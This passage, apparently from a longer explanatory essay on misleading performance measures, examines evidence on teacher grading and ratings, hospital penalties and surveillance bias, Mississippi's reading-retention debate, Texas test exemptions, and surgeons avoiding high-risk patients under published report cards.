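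Insler and colleagues think that lenient instructors mislead students about how hard the subject is and how much work it takes. The harm was greater outside the sciences, where courses build less on earlier ones. That fits their explanation, because a habit of not working can hurt students in any subject. If the harm came from missing knowledge, it should be greatest in subjects like calculus.

These results make it unsafe to treat Bocconi's reversal as evidence about examinations. The Naval Academy's results suggest that high scores are a good sign when someone other than the teacher sets and marks the paper, and the Air Force Academy's are too imprecise to contradict this. High grades could be a bad sign, however, when teachers mark their own students. Anyone ranking teachers or courses by grades should find out who awarded the grades before drawing conclusions about the teaching.

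The evidence of reversal is more consistent for students' ratings of their teachers, which many universities use to decide on promotions. At Bocconi, a teacher one standard deviation more effective than average at raising students' later grades got a rating about half a standard deviation lower, enough to move a teacher from the middle of the ratings to the 31st percentile. Teachers who produced high grades in their own course got higher ratings. Students filled in the questionnaires before the examination, so they were not rewarding a grade they had already received. Students also gave lower ratings on cold and rainy days, although the questions were about the whole course.

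At the Air Force Academy, students' ratings of instructors also rose with marks in the current course and fell with marks in later ones, though the same doubts about the estimates apply. Insler and colleagues used ratings from the website RateMyProfessors, which covered 321 of the Naval Academy's 686 instructors in these courses, with about 13 ratings each. Students of highly rated instructors did worse in the next course. But among instructors whom students found equally difficult, students of the higher-rated ones did better. So students apparently recognise good teaching, but they also give instructors lower ratings for making them work hard, even though the hard work helps them later.

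### Teachers whose pupils earned more

The best evidence from schools points against a reversal. *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers II* (Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff, 2013) linked the school records of more than a million children to tax records. Children whose primary-school teachers had high value added were more likely to go to college, earned more, and were less likely to have children as teenagers. An earlier version, *The Long-Term Impacts of Teachers* (2011), estimated that having a teacher one standard deviation better for one year raised earnings at age 28 by about 1 per cent.

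Chetty and colleagues also estimated that replacing a teacher in the bottom 5 per cent on value added with an average one would raise the pupils' combined lifetime income by about $250,000 per classroom, or $10,000 per pupil in a class of 25. These figures are present values, meaning that future earnings are discounted.

If high value added came mostly from drilling that left pupils worse off, those pupils should have gone on to earn less. On average, value added did not rank these teachers in reverse order, although individual teachers could still be misranked.

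Unlike the academies, these schools did not assign pupils to teachers at random, which weakens this evidence. If heads give the most promising pupils to certain teachers, those teachers will seem to raise both scores and earnings. In 2010 the economist Jesse Rothstein applied ordinary value-added methods to fifth-grade teachers and found large "effects" on their pupils' fourth-grade scores. The teachers had not yet taught these pupils in fourth grade, so the effects must have come from how schools formed the classes. When Carrell and West tried the same test at the Air Force Academy, they found that professors of later courses had no effect on earlier calculus marks.

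Rothstein later questioned Chetty's results too. Chetty and colleagues have published a reply, a note on tests that use pupils' earlier scores, and a companion paper on bias in value added. Insler and colleagues think Chetty's team dealt with the problem effectively. The team's conclusion still needs more assumptions than one based on random allocation, but they had nearly a hundred times as many pupils as Carrell and West.

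Differences in stakes don't explain why the results from the schools and the Air Force Academy differed. In the years Chetty and colleagues studied, the school district did not generally reward or dismiss teachers based on their value added. Carrell and West also describe no bonus or penalty for calculus marks, and they calculated the professors' value added themselves afterwards.

The nature of the test seems a better explanation. The calculus professors had seen the examination paper, which made narrow preparation easy. A child who learns to read well in primary school uses that skill in every later subject, whereas a student can memorise a method of integration for one examination and then forget it. But even in schools, Jacob, Lefgren and Sims, whom Carrell and West cite, found that only about 20 per cent of a teacher's effect on scores remained a year later. The pupils' higher earnings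 may come from that remainder, or from habits and attitudes that the tests did not measure. There may also be little to explain, since the Air Force Academy's results are too imprecise to rule out an ordinary positive relationship.

The lack of stakes matters for acting on Chetty's findings, because the $250,000 estimate depends on value added identifying the weakest teachers correctly. If a district dismissed the bottom 5 per cent, teachers near the cutoff might coach for the test, and the ranking could become less accurate. To check for this, the district would have to keep following pupils into later grades after the policy began, since old earnings data can't show what teachers do under new rules.

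### Hospitals that look harder for complications

Rankings can also reverse when nobody is trying to raise a score. In the 2015 fiscal year, Medicare, the American federal health insurance programme for older people, began penalising the hospitals with the worst scores for hospital-acquired conditions. These are harms patients pick up during treatment, such as an infection from a catheter or a blood clot after surgery. A penalised hospital loses 1 per cent of its Medicare payments for the year.

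Medicare penalised 721 of the 3,284 hospitals in the programme that year, or 22 per cent. Researchers compared the penalties with their own quality score, which ran from 0 to 8. A hospital earned points for treating many patients, holding accreditations and offering advanced services. The penalties fell mostly on hospitals with higher scores.

| What the hospitals differed in | Share penalised | Share penalised |
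|---|---|---|
| Quality score | Score of 0: 12.6% | Score of 8: 67.3% |
| Teaching | None: 17.0% | Very major teaching hospital: 62.2% |
| Accreditation by the Joint Commission | No: 14.4% | Yes: 24.0% |
| Complexity of patients' conditions | Lowest quarter: 12.1% | Highest quarter: 32.8% |
| Safety-net hospital, serving many poor patients | No: 19.9% | Yes: 28.3% |

Only 55 hospitals had the top score of 8, and Medicare penalised 37 of them. It penalised 53 of the 422 hospitals with a score of 0.

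Size, accreditation and advanced equipment are not the same as good care, so the researchers also looked at ten published measures of how hospitals treated surgical patients, heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. Hospitals with higher quality scores did significantly better on nine of the ten, which makes the pattern much harder to dismiss as a flaw in the researchers' own score.

One explanation is surveillance bias, where whoever looks harder for a problem finds more of it. A blood clot in the leg may cause no symptoms, so a hospital that scans only patients with swollen legs will miss many clots.

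Suppose two hospitals each operate on 1,000 patients. The first takes great care to prevent clots, and only 15 of its patients develop one. It scans anyone who might have a clot and finds 14 of the 15. In the second hospital, 20 patients develop a clot, but it scans few people and finds only 8. The first hospital therefore reports a rate of 1.4 per cent and the second 0.8 per cent. If Medicare penalises only one of them, it will penalise the first for appearing nearly twice as dangerous, although fewer of its patients had clots and almost all of those who did could get treatment.

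Neither hospital in this example has cheated, and the second may not know that it is missing clots. But the penalty gives the first hospital a reason to scan less, which would improve its score and leave some of its patients untreated.

Sicker patients are the other obvious explanation. Large teaching hospitals take the most difficult cases, and a frail patient who spends three weeks in intensive care has many more chances to catch an infection than a healthy one who stays overnight. If Medicare's risk adjustment doesn't fully account for this, a hospital can give better care than its neighbour to every kind of patient and still report more complications.

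The published figures give this second explanation some support. The unadjusted odds of a penalty were about eight times as high at very major teaching hospitals as at non-teaching hospitals. After the researchers adjusted for other hospital characteristics, the odds were 2.6 times as high. Much of the difference was therefore associated with those characteristics, and the complexity of patients' conditions was itself strongly associated with penalties. The remaining difference could reflect more thorough testing, or illness that the records did not capture.

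Comparing hospitals with similar patients can help tell the two apart. If the hospitals that do more scans and laboratory tests report more complications, but their patients are no more likely to die, they are probably finding more complications rather than causing more. If the gap in complications disappears among similar patients, testing was probably not the reason for it. Someone with only a published ranking can still ask how often each hospital tests, and look for outcomes that staff would notice without a scan.

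It is also possible that the teaching hospitals really were worse at preventing the harms that Medicare was trying to reduce. A hospital can be excellent at treating heart attacks and careless about catheters, and most of the ten measures had little to do with those harms. The figures show convincingly that the penalties did not follow overall quality of care, but they can't show that the penalised hospitals were safer. That would require a count of complications that did not depend on how hard each hospital looked for them.

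Later evidence gives little sign that the penalties improved safety. Hospitals that only just qualified for a penalty did not clearly reduce complications, readmissions or deaths afterwards compared with hospitals that only just avoided one. Medicare has since revised how it calculates the scores. It charged no penalties in fiscal year 2023 because the pandemic had distorted the data, and resumed them in 2024.

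## Find the pupils missing from the average

A school's average depends on which pupils it tests, just as a hospital's complication rate depends on which patients it scans. If the weakest pupils are absent, exempt or in another grade on examination day, the average rises even though nobody has learned more.

An audit test doesn't protect against missing pupils. The NAEP tests particular grades, so anything that changes who is in fourth grade changes the fourth-grade average, even if nobody intends it. Wainer, Grabovsky and Robinson (2026), in *On education miracles in general (and those in Mississippi in particular)*, point out that Hurricane Katrina drove thousands of low-scoring pupils out of New Orleans, which raised the city's average.

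### How to rebuild the denominator

1. Start from everyone who should have sat the test. The safest group is all the children who started school in the same year, because a school can't easily alter it afterwards.
2. Count those who sat the test and account for the rest. They may be repeating a grade, exempt, suspended, taking a different course or at another school.
3. Find out whether the missing pupils sit the test later, and in which year's results they appear.
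4. Give the missing pupils a plausible score, put them back into the average for both years, and see how much of the rise is left.

Suppose 1,000 pupils should sit a test each year. Last year 950 sat it and averaged 66 points. This year 870 sat it and averaged 70, and the head teacher announces a rise of 4 points. If the missing pupils would have averaged 45 in both years, the averages for all 1,000 are about 65 and 66.8, a rise of 1.8 points. If they would have averaged 55, the rise is 2.6 points. Since the result depends on the score assumed for the missing pupils, it is worth trying several.

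Enrolment figures for each grade are often enough to show that something is wrong. A ninth grade much larger than the tenth suggests that pupils are repeating the year or leaving.

### Mississippi and the truncation formula

Mississippi, the poorest American state, passed a Literacy-Based Promotion Act in 2013. The law introduced reading screening, teacher training and coaches for weak schools. From spring 2015, third-graders who failed a reading test also had to repeat the year unless they qualified for an exemption. *Yes, Virginia, There Was a Mississippi Miracle* (von Hippel and Hogan, 2026) reports that the state's fourth-grade reading score on the NAEP rose by 11 points, or nearly 0.3 SD, between 2013 and 2019. Mississippi moved from 49th to 29th among the states, and its average pupil moved from the 36th percentile to the 47th. Other states began to copy the law.

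Wainer and colleagues think most of the gain came from the rule on repeating. If the weakest readers stay in third grade, they aren't in fourth grade when the NAEP arrives. To show how much this could matter, they work out what happens to the average of a bell curve when the lowest fraction of scores, p, disappears. The average of the remaining scores rises, in SD, by

φ(Φ⁻¹(p)) / (1 − p)

Φ⁻¹(p) is the cut-off, the score with a fraction p of the scores below it, and φ is the height of the curve there. The formula holds because the scores, measured from the original average, add up to zero. Those below the cut-off contribute −φ to that total, so the rest contribute +φ. Dividing by their share, 1 − p, gives their new average.

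In 2018–19 Mississippi's schools held back 9.6 per cent of third-graders, the highest of three rates that Wainer and colleagues list. At p = 0.096 the cut-off lies 1.30 SD below the average, the curve's height there is 0.170, and the formula gives a rise of 0.170 / 0.904, or about 0.19 SD. But they claim a rise of "at least 0.25 standard deviations". To explain the difference, they point to pupils held back in earlier grades, though they say they don't know how those rates combine with the third-grade one. Schools would have to hold back between 13 and 14 per cent of pupils in all to produce a rise of 0.25 SD. Earlier retention would also need to have increased since 2013, because a practice that was equally common before the law can't explain a rise after it.

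### The pupils come back

The larger problem is that the formula treats pupils who are held back as if they disappear, when in fact they repeat a year and then move up. The economist Noah Spencer, whose 2024 study had credited the law with much of the improvement, makes this reply in *Last post on the estimated effects of Mississippi school reforms*. Each year, the fourth grade loses the weak readers who have just been held back but gains those who were held back the year before.

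*The Mississippi Miracle*, Robinson and Wainer's May 2026 follow-up in Skeptic, contains the figures needed to check this. The 2017 NAEP, for example, tested the fourth grade of 2016–17. It missed the children schools had held back in third grade at the end of 2015–16 but included those held back a year earlier, who had by then finished their second year of third grade.

| NAEP year | Share of third-graders held back the year before, and so missing | Share held back two years before, and so returning |
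|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5.6% | 8.0% |
| 2019 | 3.4% | 3.8% |
| 2024 | 7.1% | 9.4% |

In each of these years, more held-back pupils were entering fourth grade than were missing from it, apart from the few who repeated twice or left the state. The 9.6 per cent doesn't affect these comparisons, because those children would have reached fourth grade in 2019–20, when there was no NAEP in reading. A state could cheat by holding back more pupils just before a NAEP year and fewer at other times. Kelsey Piper considered this possibility in The Argument's *A lot of people are way too eager to declare Mississippi a myth* and found the opposite in the recent figures, with more pupils held back in 2022, before a year without the test, than in 2023.

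Retention under the new law also came too late to explain the first part of the rise. The rule first applied to the third-graders of 2014–15, so it could not have affected the fourth-graders who sat the NAEP in 2015. By then Mississippi had already gained about 6 of its 11 points, though some of those 6 may be a recovery from an unusually poor result in 2013.

Delay can still raise an average a little, because the returning pupils have had an extra year to learn. Suppose a fourth grade of 100 pupils would average 200 points, and the weakest five would average 125. If those five never take the test, the other 95 average 204, a gain of 4 points. Suppose instead that they repeat third grade and average 145 when they take the fourth-grade test. If the school holds back five pupils every year, each later fourth grade has 95 promoted pupils and five repeaters and averages 201, a gain of 1 point.

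Estimates for Mississippi itself come out near the smaller figure:

- Spencer attributes about 22 per cent of the law's effect in 2017 to retention, and says that the calculation needs strong assumptions. Retention probably mattered less in 2019, because schools had held back only 3.8 per cent of third-graders in 2016–17, compared with 3.3 per cent before the law.
- Gregory Camilli of Rutgers University ran his own simulation for a review published in July 2026. Camilli (2026), in *NEPC Review*, took the state's scores from 2013, removed an extra 2.4 per cent of pupils, most of them weak readers, and found that the average rose by 1.07 points. Removing strictly the lowest 2.4 per cent would have raised it by 2.36. He did not put the pupils back a year later, so even the smaller figure may be too high.
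- Mahmud (2025), in *Does State-Mandated Third-Grade Reading Retention Policy Improve Achievement?*, compared Mississippi and three other states that made weak readers repeat with states that had similar reading programmes but left the decision to schools. The compulsory rule added 0.014 SD, which was not statistically significant. In Mississippi alone it added 0.041 SD, out of 0.10 to 0.16 for the whole package.

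Camilli puts the effect claimed by Wainer and colleagues at 9.2 NAEP points. He notes that they did not account for pupils already being held back before the law, or for the pupils who return.

The Skeptic article applied the same formula to the 5.6 per cent of third-graders held back in 2016. The formula predicts a rise of about 4 points, but scores rose by only 1 between 2015 and 2017. Robinson and Wainer took this to mean that the rest of the law had lowered scores slightly. A simpler explanation is that the prediction was wrong, because 8 per cent of the previous year's third-graders had been held back and were now rejoining the tested group.

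### What the spread of scores can show

Removing the lowest-scoring pupils raises the low percentiles more than the high ones. If the lowest tenth of a bell curve with a standard deviation of 37 points, which is about right for the NAEP, were missing, the 10th percentile would rise by about 15 points, the median by 5 and the 90th percentile by only 2. Delaying those pupils should barely affect the top scores.

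The Argument challenges Wainer and colleagues with Mississippi's scores between 2005 and 2024, which rose by 13 points at the 10th percentile, 16 at the median and 13 at the 90th percentile. Missing pupils can't account for such an even gain.

But about half of those years came before the law. Camilli compared Mississippi with Louisiana, a similar state without a third-grade rule, from 2013 to 2019. Mississippi gained 10.6 points more than Louisiana at the 10th percentile, 5.3 more at the median and 0.9 more at the 90th. Missing pupils would leave roughly that pattern, but so would a law that helped the weakest readers most, so the percentiles don't settle the argument for the period that matters. Louisiana is also an imperfect comparison, because until 2017 it made some fourth-graders repeat the year, which changed which pupils its average included. The count of missing and returning pupils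 is better evidence than either set of percentiles.

### Mistakes about the rankings

The article by Wainer and colleagues attracted attention before it was published, partly because a draft got Mississippi's rankings wrong. The draft put the state in a tie for 50th in fourth-grade mathematics in 2024 and 50th in eighth grade, but Mississippi was 16th and 35th. When Piper asked about the error, the authors acknowledged it and had it corrected before publication.

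The published article still misdescribes Spencer's method. It says that he used earlier years in Mississippi as his control group, but Spencer says he compared Mississippi with a weighted average of other states whose scores had moved in the same way before the law. Unlike a comparison with earlier years, this allows for national trends. None of this makes the formula wrong, but it suggests that the authors had not looked closely at Mississippi before applying it.

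Another ranking, which puts Mississippi first in the country after adjusting for poverty and race, needs a separate check of which pupils it counts as poor. The adjustment uses eligibility for free or reduced-price school lunches as a sign of poverty. In Mississippi the share of eligible pupils rose from 74.9 per cent in 2014–15 to 99.7 per cent in 2022, according to the Skeptic article, largely because a federal programme lets schools in poor areas give every pupil free meals without asking about family income. Once nearly every child counts as poor, the average for "poor" pupils includes the children of doctors and lawyers. Comparing it with the average in a state that still checks incomes gives Mississippi an unfair advantage. This affects the adjusted ranking but not the raw scores.

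### Do the gains last?

Sceptics rely heavily on the eighth-grade results. In 2024, Mississippi's fourth-graders tied for about eighth place in reading and its eighth-graders tied for 42nd. Since 2005, the fourth-grade score has risen by 15 points and the eighth-grade score by 2. KQED quotes Dan McGrath, a retired official who oversaw the NAEP, asking why the improvement has not reached eighth grade yet. More of the state's eighth-graders scored at the bottom in 2019 than in 2013, and by 2024 only the scores of stronger students had recovered a little.

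The 2019 figures are a weak test of the law, since those pupils were already in third grade in its first year. The eighth-graders of 2022 and 2024 had been under the law since kindergarten, but they had also lived through the pandemic. Spencer found that the law's effects on the state's own tests lasted at least until seventh grade, with some fading. He also ran a quick analysis of the eighth-grade NAEP and found positive effects, though he is reluctant to read much into post-pandemic results. Mississippi's eighth-grade score has fallen less than the country's since 2019, so a rise of 2 points may understate what its schools achieved.

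A more basic problem is that fading doesn't show that pupils were missing. A child who repeated third grade is still a year older than most of the class in eighth grade, so any advantage that delay gives an average should remain. Real gains in early reading can also fade, for instance if middle schools don't build on them. The eighth-grade results are a good reason to doubt that the law made children better readers for life, but they give little evidence about who sat the test in fourth grade.

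Another doubt is whether extra help during the test has raised Mississippi's average. The share of the state's fourth-graders recorded in the NAEP as having a disability rose from 9 per cent in 2003 to 20 per cent in 2024, and the share who took the test with help such as extra time rose from 1 to 12 per cent. These pupils are included in the average, but the help may raise their scores. If it adds 10 points to each of their scores, its wider use would have raised the state's average by about 1.1 points over those two decades. Spencer found no statistically significant effect of the law on the share of test-takers with a disability.

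Camilli is more suspicious of test preparation. Third-graders spent over 11 hours on state tests in 2014–15, more than any other grade, and in two weak districts teachers stopped teaching new content after the third quarter of the year and drilled for the test every day. The state had also revised its test to resemble the NAEP. That weakens the NAEP as an audit test, because pupils who practise for one are partly practising for the other. Test preparation would also explain why mathematics scores rose along with reading scores, although the law was about reading.

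The evidence seems to settle the argument about missing pupils. Mississippi's fourth-graders really did score much higher, and holding pupils back accounts for perhaps a point of the rise. It is still unclear how much of the rest came from better teaching, more testing or improvements that began before 2013. Robinson and Wainer are right that a randomised experiment would have been the best way to find out. Following individual children through the state's records would be cheaper and would also show what became of those who repeated the year.

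### When pupils leave the average and do worse

An earlier policy in Texas suggests that children who are held back can lose a good deal. In the early 2000s the state gave third-graders three chances to pass a reading test and told schools to hold back those who failed, though parents could ask for an exemption. Jiee Zhong, an economist at Miami University, compared children who had narrowly failed with otherwise similar children who had narrowly passed. Chalkbeat's *Holding kids back in 3rd grade can raise test scores* (2026) reports that the repeaters had much higher scores by the end of fourth grade, but that this advantage then faded. The repeaters were 9 percentage points less likely to finish high school, and at 26 they earned nearly $3,500 (19 per cent) less a year.

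For those children, a higher test score went with a worse outcome. The result may not carry over to Mississippi, which gives its repeaters intensive extra help. Florida's similar policy also raised scores, but according to Mahmud's summary of the research there, the gains faded, and there was some extra disciplinary trouble in the first two years.

### Special education in Texas

Texas schools in the 1990s could permanently remove pupils from their ratings by placing them in special education. Ratings depended on the pass rate in the state test, the TAAS, and the scores of pupils in special education didn't count towards it. Walter Haney, in *The Myth of the Texas Miracle in Education* (2000), found that the number of tenth-graders in special education who sat the test nearly doubled between 1994 and 1998. He also found that schools were making far more black and Hispanic pupils repeat ninth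 grade, the year before the graduation test.

The truncation formula suits this case better than it suits Mississippi's, because an exempt pupil doesn't return to the average a year later. If the exempt share doubles from 4 to 8 per cent, and the exempt pupils are always the lowest scorers, the boost to the average grows from 0.09 to 0.16 SD, a spurious gain of 0.07 SD. In practice the gain would be smaller, since not every exempt pupil is among the weakest. Exemptions on this scale could explain only a small part of a rise as large as the one Texas reported in fourth-grade reading.

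A rise in the number of pupils in special education doesn't prove manipulation either, because schools may have become better at recognising learning difficulties. In *Tinkering Toward Accolades* (2006), Julie Berry Cullen and Randall Reback tested this explanation by looking at which schools stood to gain from exemptions. A school's rating depended on its overall pass rate and on the pass rates of separate groups, such as its black, Hispanic and poor pupils. Where one group's result was holding down the rating, exempting a few more pupils in that group could raise it. Cullen and Reback found that exemptions followed these incentives across groups and schools to a moderate extent, a pattern that better diagnosis would not produce.

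El Paso's superintendent, Lorenzo Garcia, went much further. He kept low scorers away from the tenth-grade test by having them transferred, dismissed, held back in ninth grade or moved straight to eleventh. He was later arrested. A pupil who skips a grade looks like a success in most records, so it helps to start with everyone who entered the school rather than with the tenth-grade register.

### The same pressure with opposite results

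Pressure from ratings didn't always lead Texas schools to hide their weak pupils. In *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings* (2016), David Deming, Sarah Cohodes and colleagues studied the same system, following high-school pupils of the 1990s into college and work. The required pass rates rose over time, so the same school could be safe one year and in danger the next. Deming and colleagues used pupils' earlier scores to predict how close each year group would bring its school to a threshold.

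Schools at risk of the lowest rating, Low-Performing, raised their pupils' test scores. Those pupils were later more likely to go to college and complete a four-year degree, and they earned more at 25. Pupils at schools with a chance of a higher rating saw no such benefit overall. The low-scoring pupils at these schools ended up with less education and lower earnings, and the schools had put more of them into special education.

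Suppose a school has 200 pupils, of whom 80 pass, and needs a pass rate of 50 per cent to avoid the lowest rating. It would have to exempt 40 failing pupils, which would be hard to justify and easy to notice, so it has little choice but to teach more of them to pass. In a second school, 156 out of 200 pass, and the next rating up requires 80 per cent. This school can reach the higher rating without teaching any more pupils to pass, because exempting five failing pupils leaves 156 passes out of 195, which is exactly 80 per cent.

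The study matters because it measures harm to pupils as well as distortion of the score. It also helps readers decide which schools' exemptions to check. A school that has just reached a high rating with very few failing pupils deserves a closer check than one that has just risen above the lowest rating.

### Suspensions at test time

Pupils can also be missing for just a few days, when schools suspend them. David Figlio's *Testing, Crime and Punishment* (2006) examined school discipline in several Florida districts in the years around the introduction of high-stakes tests. It used 41,803 incidents in which schools suspended two pupils together and both pupils' test scores from the year before were available. Comparing the two pupils in each incident makes it much less likely that one received a longer suspension simply for doing something worse on a different occasion.

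Low scorers got longer suspensions than high scorers throughout the year, which could reflect prejudice, past behaviour or unequal parts in the incident. But the gap grew substantially around the tests, and only in the grades whose scores counted, a pattern that none of these explains. Figlio's results are stronger evidence of what schools were trying to do than of how much they gained, because suspending a few pupils will seldom change a school's average much. Anyone with attendance records can run a similar check by comparing absences in the test week with those in an ordinary week, separately for strong and weak pupils.

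### Houston since 2023

Houston raises the same question about delay as Mississippi. Since Texas took over the city's school district in 2023, the share of pupils meeting the state's standard in two high-school examinations, biology and Algebra I, has risen by between 17 and 23 percentage points, according to Wainer and colleagues.

The charge comes from the Texas journalist Michael Hardy, who reported in 2025 that the district had moved thousands of pupils into less demanding science and mathematics courses. Many of these pupils were probably weak, and the move delayed their state examination by at least a year. The district can answer that a pupil who is far behind will learn more from a preparatory course than from failing biology. That may well be true, but even a delay that helped the pupils would inflate the first year's pass rate.

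The delayed pupils' later examination results help to separate the two. Suppose that 600 out of 1,000 ninth-graders would normally pass biology. The district moves 250 of the weakest, including 50 who would have passed, into another course. The pass rate rises from 60 per cent to 73 per cent, or 550 out of 750. A year later the 250 take biology alongside the next 750 ninth-graders, of whom 550 again pass. Thanks to their preparation, 100 of the 250 pass instead of 50. The rate is now 650 out of 1,000, or 65 per cent. The preparatory year helped, but it raised the pass rate by 5 points, not the 13 the district could have announced at first.

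We should therefore ask Houston for the share of all pupils entering ninth grade in a given year who had passed biology by the end of tenth or eleventh grade, and compare it with the same share for those who entered before 2023. Pupils who left the district should be counted separately. A pass rate among those who sat the examination in one spring can't show whether the delayed pupils learned the biology later or never took it.

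## Find the patients who were refused treatment

A hospital's average can leave people out too. The pupils Mississippi held back took the test a year later, but patients a surgeon turns away never appear in the surgical results, even if they die.

Suppose two hospitals with equally good surgeons each receive 100 patients who might need a heart operation. At each hospital, 80 are low-risk, and 1 per cent of them die with the operation. The other 20 are high-risk, and 10 per cent of them die with the operation and 25 per cent without it. Hospital A operates on all 100 patients, while Hospital B refuses the 20 high-risk ones.

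| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients operated on | 100 | 80 |
| Expected deaths after surgery | 0.8 + 2 = 2.8 | 0.8 |
| Published mortality | 2.8% | 1% |
| Expected deaths among refused patients | 0 | 5 |
| Expected deaths among all 100 | 2.8 | 5.8 |

Hospital B ranks first, but twice as many of its patients die. Better surgery could not make up for this, because five of its 100 patients would still die even if every low-risk patient survived.

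Refusing patients doesn't always harm them, though. If Hospital A takes the 20 patients whom B turned away, it operates on 120 people and loses 4.8 of them, or 4 per cent, while B still publishes 1 per cent. The ranking is now even more unfair to A, but no more patients die in total than if each hospital had treated its own. The operation may also be more dangerous than going without it. If 25 per cent of high-risk patients died with it and 10 per cent without it, A would lose 5.8 of its 100 patients and B only 2.8, and B would deserve to come top. So we need to know what happened to the sick patients whom hospitals turned away, not just that they were turned away.

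### Why risk adjustment only partly solves this

To adjust a hospital's death rate for risk, analysts usually start with a statistical model that uses medical records to estimate each patient's chance of dying. They add up the estimates for all the hospital's patients to get its expected deaths. Then they divide its actual deaths by its expected deaths and multiply the result by the average death rate of all hospitals.

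With perfect predictions, Hospital B would gain nothing by refusing the sick. A would lose 2.8 patients against 2.8 expected, B would lose 0.8 against 0.8 expected, and both would get the average rate. B's rate would still look better than it should, because the five people who died without an operation aren't counted anywhere.

Doctors know things about their patients that the records leave out. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) gives diabetes and heart failure as examples. A model may adjust for whether a patient has diabetes, but a surgeon can also see how severe it is.

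Suppose the records identify only 10 of the 20 high-risk patients and make the other 10 look low-risk. A model based on hospitals that treat everybody would give the 10 known high-risk patients a risk of 10 per cent. An average of 1.8 of the remaining 90 patients die, so it would give each of them a risk of 2 per cent. Hospital B's surgeons can tell who is frail, and they refuse all 20 high-risk patients. The model then predicts 1.6 deaths among B's 80 patients, but only 0.8 occur, so B still looks twice as safe as A after risk adjustment.

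Dranove and colleagues add two reasons why surgeons might refuse sick patients even if the records were complete. Skill probably matters most in difficult cases, so a poor surgeon who operates only on healthy people is hard to tell from a good one. Surgeons may also fear bad luck. A surgeon who operates on 20 patients, each with a 10 per cent risk of dying, would lose two on average, but has about a 13 per cent chance of losing four or more. If ranking last would ruin a career and ranking first would bring only a little praise, a cautious surgeon will avoid such patients, even if the risk adjustment is fair on average.

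### What New York and Pennsylvania published

The best-known test of these ideas concerns coronary artery bypass surgery, in which a surgeon uses a blood vessel from elsewhere in the body to carry blood round a blocked heart artery. Most bypass operations are planned, so surgeons have time to refuse patients.

New York's Department of Health began collecting data on these operations in 1989. From December 1990 it published each hospital's death rate for the previous year, both raw and risk-adjusted. *The Impact of Provider-Specific Report Cards on Coronary Artery Bypass Graft Volume* recounts that the newspaper Newsday sued the state for individual providers' figures. By 1992 the state was publishing surgeons' results too. Pennsylvania issued its own report card on hospitals and surgeons in November 1992.

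A surgeon's rating could depend on very few deaths. According to Relias Media's *NY hospitals offer benchmark for CABG*, New York's report on 1994 covered 31 hospitals and listed every surgeon who had done more than 200 bypass operations in three years. At a death rate of 2.5 per cent, five of 200 patients would die, and two more deaths would raise the rate to 3.5 per cent.

New York's risk adjustment was good by the standards of its time, and it used clinical details that ordinary hospital discharge records don't contain. Hannan and colleagues (1994), in *Improving the Outcomes of Coronary Artery Bypass Surgery in New York State*, tested the model on all 57,187 patients in the state who had bypass surgery alone from 1989 to 1992. They sorted them into ten levels of severity and found no significant difference between actual and predicted deaths at any level.

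That is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out a reward for refusing patients. The model in the example above would pass the same test at hospitals that treat everybody. It would predict one death among the known high-risk patients and 1.8 among the rest, matching the deaths observed. Yet it made Hospital B look twice as safe as it was. New York's test also covered only patients whom surgeons had accepted.

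### What surgeons said they did

*Influence of Cardiac-Surgery Performance Reports on Referral Practices and Access to Care* (Schneider and Epstein, 1996) reports a 1995 survey of a random half of Pennsylvania's heart surgeons and of the cardiologists who refer patients to them. Of the surgeons, 63 per cent said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients, and 59 per cent of the cardiologists said they had more difficulty finding a surgeon for such patients.

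Surgeons had a motive to exaggerate, since many doctors in both groups disliked the guide. Across the two groups, 79 per cent complained of inadequate risk adjustment and 53 per cent of unreliable data. But admitting to avoiding the sick is unflattering, and the cardiologists, whose own results the guide did not publish, described the same problem from their experience of referring patients. The guide also did little to steer patients towards better surgeons. Eighty-seven per cent of the cardiologists said it had little or no influence on whom they recommended.

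A survey of surgeons in New York came closer to isolating the effect of publication. It asked them to compare two patients with the same risk of dying, one who needed bypass surgery and one who needed repair of a torn aorta, an operation whose results the state did not publish. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) reports that 66 per cent would be less likely to operate on the bypass patient. Since the risk was the same, medical caution alone can't explain the difference. But these were answers to a questionnaire, and they don't show how many real patients went without surgery.

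If New York's surgeons were refusing patients, some of those patients should have turned up in other states. Omoigui and colleagues reported in 1996 that a larger percentage of high-risk bypass patients left New York for surgery after the report cards began. But in *The effects of New York's bypass surgery provider profiling* (1998), Peterson, DeLong and colleagues examined national Medicare records and found no sign that more patients were leaving. The share of older New York bypass patients who had the operation in another state fell from 12.5 to 11.3 per cent, according to California Healthline's *CARDIAC CARE*.

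Both findings could be true. Suppose that 125 out of 1,000 patients used to leave the state, 25 of them high-risk, and that 113 now leave, 35 of them high-risk. The total has fallen even though more high-risk patients are leaving. Peterson's figures make a general exodus from New York implausible, but they provide little evidence about a small group of desperately ill patients. A count of operations, in any state, also omits patients who never had one.

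### Following everyone who had a heart attack

To include patients who were refused surgery, Dranove and colleagues started with people who had heart attacks, who usually go to hospital whether or not a surgeon will later want to operate. Report cards can change which of these patients have surgery, but they should barely change who is in this group. The researchers checked this and found that the rate of heart attacks among people over 65 had not changed noticeably with the report cards.

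Their records covered about 1.77 million older Medicare patients admitted with a heart attack between 1987 and 1994, and 968,000 who had bypass surgery, with or without a heart attack. They compared the changes in New York and Pennsylvania after the report cards began with changes in other states over the same years. To judge how ill patients were before treatment, they used the cost of each patient's hospital care in the previous year. This measure is rough, but surgeons could not alter it by filling in the report-card forms differently.

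| Average hospital spending in the year before admission | 1990 | 1994 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass patients, New York and Pennsylvania | $4,850 | $4,511 | −7.0% |
| Bypass patients, Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey | $5,015 | $4,934 | −1.6% |
| Bypass patients, all other states | $3,657 | $3,660 | +0.1% |
| Heart-attack patients, New York and Pennsylvania | $3,110 | $3,373 | +8.5% |
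| Heart-attack patients, Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey | $3,055 | $3,318 | +8.6% |
| Heart-attack patients, all other states | $2,660 | $2,910 | +9.4% |

Heart-attack patients became more expensive at about the same pace everywhere. Only surgeons in the two states with report cards shifted markedly towards patients who had previously needed little hospital care. After allowing for hospitals' characteristics, Dranove and colleagues estimated that the severity of bypass patients' illness in those two states fell by 3.7 to 5.3 per cent relative to other states.

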